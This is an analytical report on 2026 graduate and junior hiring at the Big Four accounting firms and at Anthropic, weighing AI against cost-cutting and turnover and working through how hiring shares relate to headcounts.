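In March 2026, KPMG announced cuts of more than 400 jobs in audit and 120 in advisory, and gave low staff turnover as the reason. It announced about 200 cuts in corporate services in July and another 200 in data and technology in September, according to *Robert Jenrick hits out at Deloitte and KPMG over job cuts* (Ward-Brennan and Alencar, 2026). Deloitte offered voluntary redundancy in 2026 to cut 200 audit jobs. Its redundancies over the past few years have also resulted from the economic slowdown, uncertainty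 about AI and hiring too many people during the pandemic.

Cost-cutting at other companies can therefore reduce graduate hiring at the Big Four. When finance chiefs stop recruiting accountants, fewer accountants leave the firms that trained them, so those firms have fewer places to fill. In a study of AI exposure, this could look like an effect of AI, because accountancy is highly exposed and the drop would mostly affect beginners.

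Deloitte kept recruiting trainees while paying other staff to leave. A recruitment freeze would have been cheaper at first, so the firm presumably wanted to avoid a shortage of newly qualified accountants three years later.

### Which tasks change

All four firms told City AM, the London business newspaper, that they had recently overhauled their graduate training or were doing so. Ward-Brennan describes AI as one of the main reasons, because it can automate many tasks that graduates used to do. Deloitte's head of UK audit, Allee Bonnard, told the Oman Observer that AI could help trainees learn faster and take on more meaningful work earlier. KPMG said its recruits would learn about AI tools from the start and that communication and critical thinking were becoming more important.

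These changes are good evidence that AI has altered junior jobs, but they don't show how many juniors a firm needs, since faster learning could lead to larger or smaller intakes.

PwC UK has left some junior work unautomated so that staff can develop judgment, according to The Irish Times' *PwC UK applications jump 35% in graduate jobs drought* (2026). Doing this work by hand costs money now, and the firm benefits only if trainees become better accountants and stay long enough to use what they learned. PwC's choice is a sign that it still expects to need experienced people. A score for what AI *could* do in an occupation may also overstate how much of trainees' work a firm has handed over to it.

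The Irish Times reports that PwC received 60,000 applications for 2,000 entry-level places, with applications up 35% on the previous year. PwC later confirmed a much lower figure of 1,300 recruits, and the 2,000 may include internships or other temporary places. Jobs at PwC became harder to get because applications rose and hiring did not, rather than because of a further cut.

### What firms choose to announce

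Company announcements overrepresent employers with steady or growing graduate schemes. When asked about their 2026 intakes, Deloitte and EY said that hiring would be broadly level, and Grant Thornton publicised its 30% increase. PwC and KPMG, which had made the deepest cuts since 2023, declined to comment. PwC confirmed a number in October, when it could describe it as "broadly consistent" with the year before.

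Firms may speak more frankly to the Bank of England's regional agents than in public, because the conversations are confidential and the Bank publishes what it hears without naming them. *The graduate labour market in Spring 2026* (Ball, 2026) summarises what the Bank reported on 19 March. Just over half of firms planned to keep staffing at current levels over the next 12 months, and large firms were more cautious about hiring than smaller ones. Many organisations said automation and AI were allowing them to meet demand without taking on more people.

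The Bank found that this was helping to reduce demand for graduates and other early-career recruits at some large professional services firms. The firms had less routine entry-level work to give them and were also under pressure to cut costs. This contradicts Amitrano's blanket denial, at least for some firms in his sector, and supports the CFOs who expected both AI and cost control to reduce graduate hiring. Ball's summary doesn't include the number of firms or places involved, so the effect could be confined to a few employers. It also describes the market before businesses had felt the full effects of the war in the Middle East.

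The Big Four's flat intakes fit the Bank's findings better than they fit the idea that AI is replacing trainees outright. A firm that can take on more work with the same staff will hire fewer graduates than it otherwise would have, but its published intake won't fall. This effect is almost impossible to see in case reports because companies don't announce the places they would have created without AI.

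### Anthropic's junior technical staff

The sharpest change at any named employer was at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the workforce by the company's own researchers. Juniors fell from 27% of new technical hires to 9%, and from 21% of all technical staff in early 2025 to 14%, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

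AI appears to have been part of the reason. In an April 2026 survey quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), one in five managers of software engineers and roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams said AI had led them to recruit fewer people. Hiring managers were also putting more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on technical knowledge, which favours people who have worked before.

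These figures are shares, and Anthropic was growing extremely fast. It tripled in size in a year, while technical employees fell from 61% of its staff to 56%. For every 1,000 employees it started with, those figures imply roughly

junior technical staff before: 1,000 × 61% × 21% = 128

junior technical staff after: 3,000 × 56% × 14% = 235

The periods don't match exactly, but the number of juniors probably rose even as their share fell. At a company that wasn't growing and took on 300 technical staff a year, the same change in hiring would cut junior hires by two-thirds, from 81 to 27.

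Anthropic also uses AI far more heavily than any ordinary company. By August 2026 its AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's instructions, were logging six hours for every hour its employees worked. That ratio overstates the agents' work, because the hours include waits of up to 30 minutes for a human reply. Still, in the ONS survey, only 9% of the large UK businesses that used AI described their use as extensive.

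Anthropic is a poor guide to a FTSE company's next graduate intake, although Wilmers and colleagues suggest that it could be a leading indicator for the wider economy. Anthropic builds the tools it uses, and many of its staff write software, one of the things AI does best. A supermarket or an insurer has older computer systems, different work and far fewer people who know how to manage AI agents. Even Deloitte was still training beginners in software development in 2026.

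Anthropic also benefits if other employers believe its agents can do this much work. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report ahead of the company's expected stock market listing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). But the report is more than an advertisement, since Anthropic acknowledges in it that its measures to protect staff, such as moving them into new roles, do nothing for young people it never hires.
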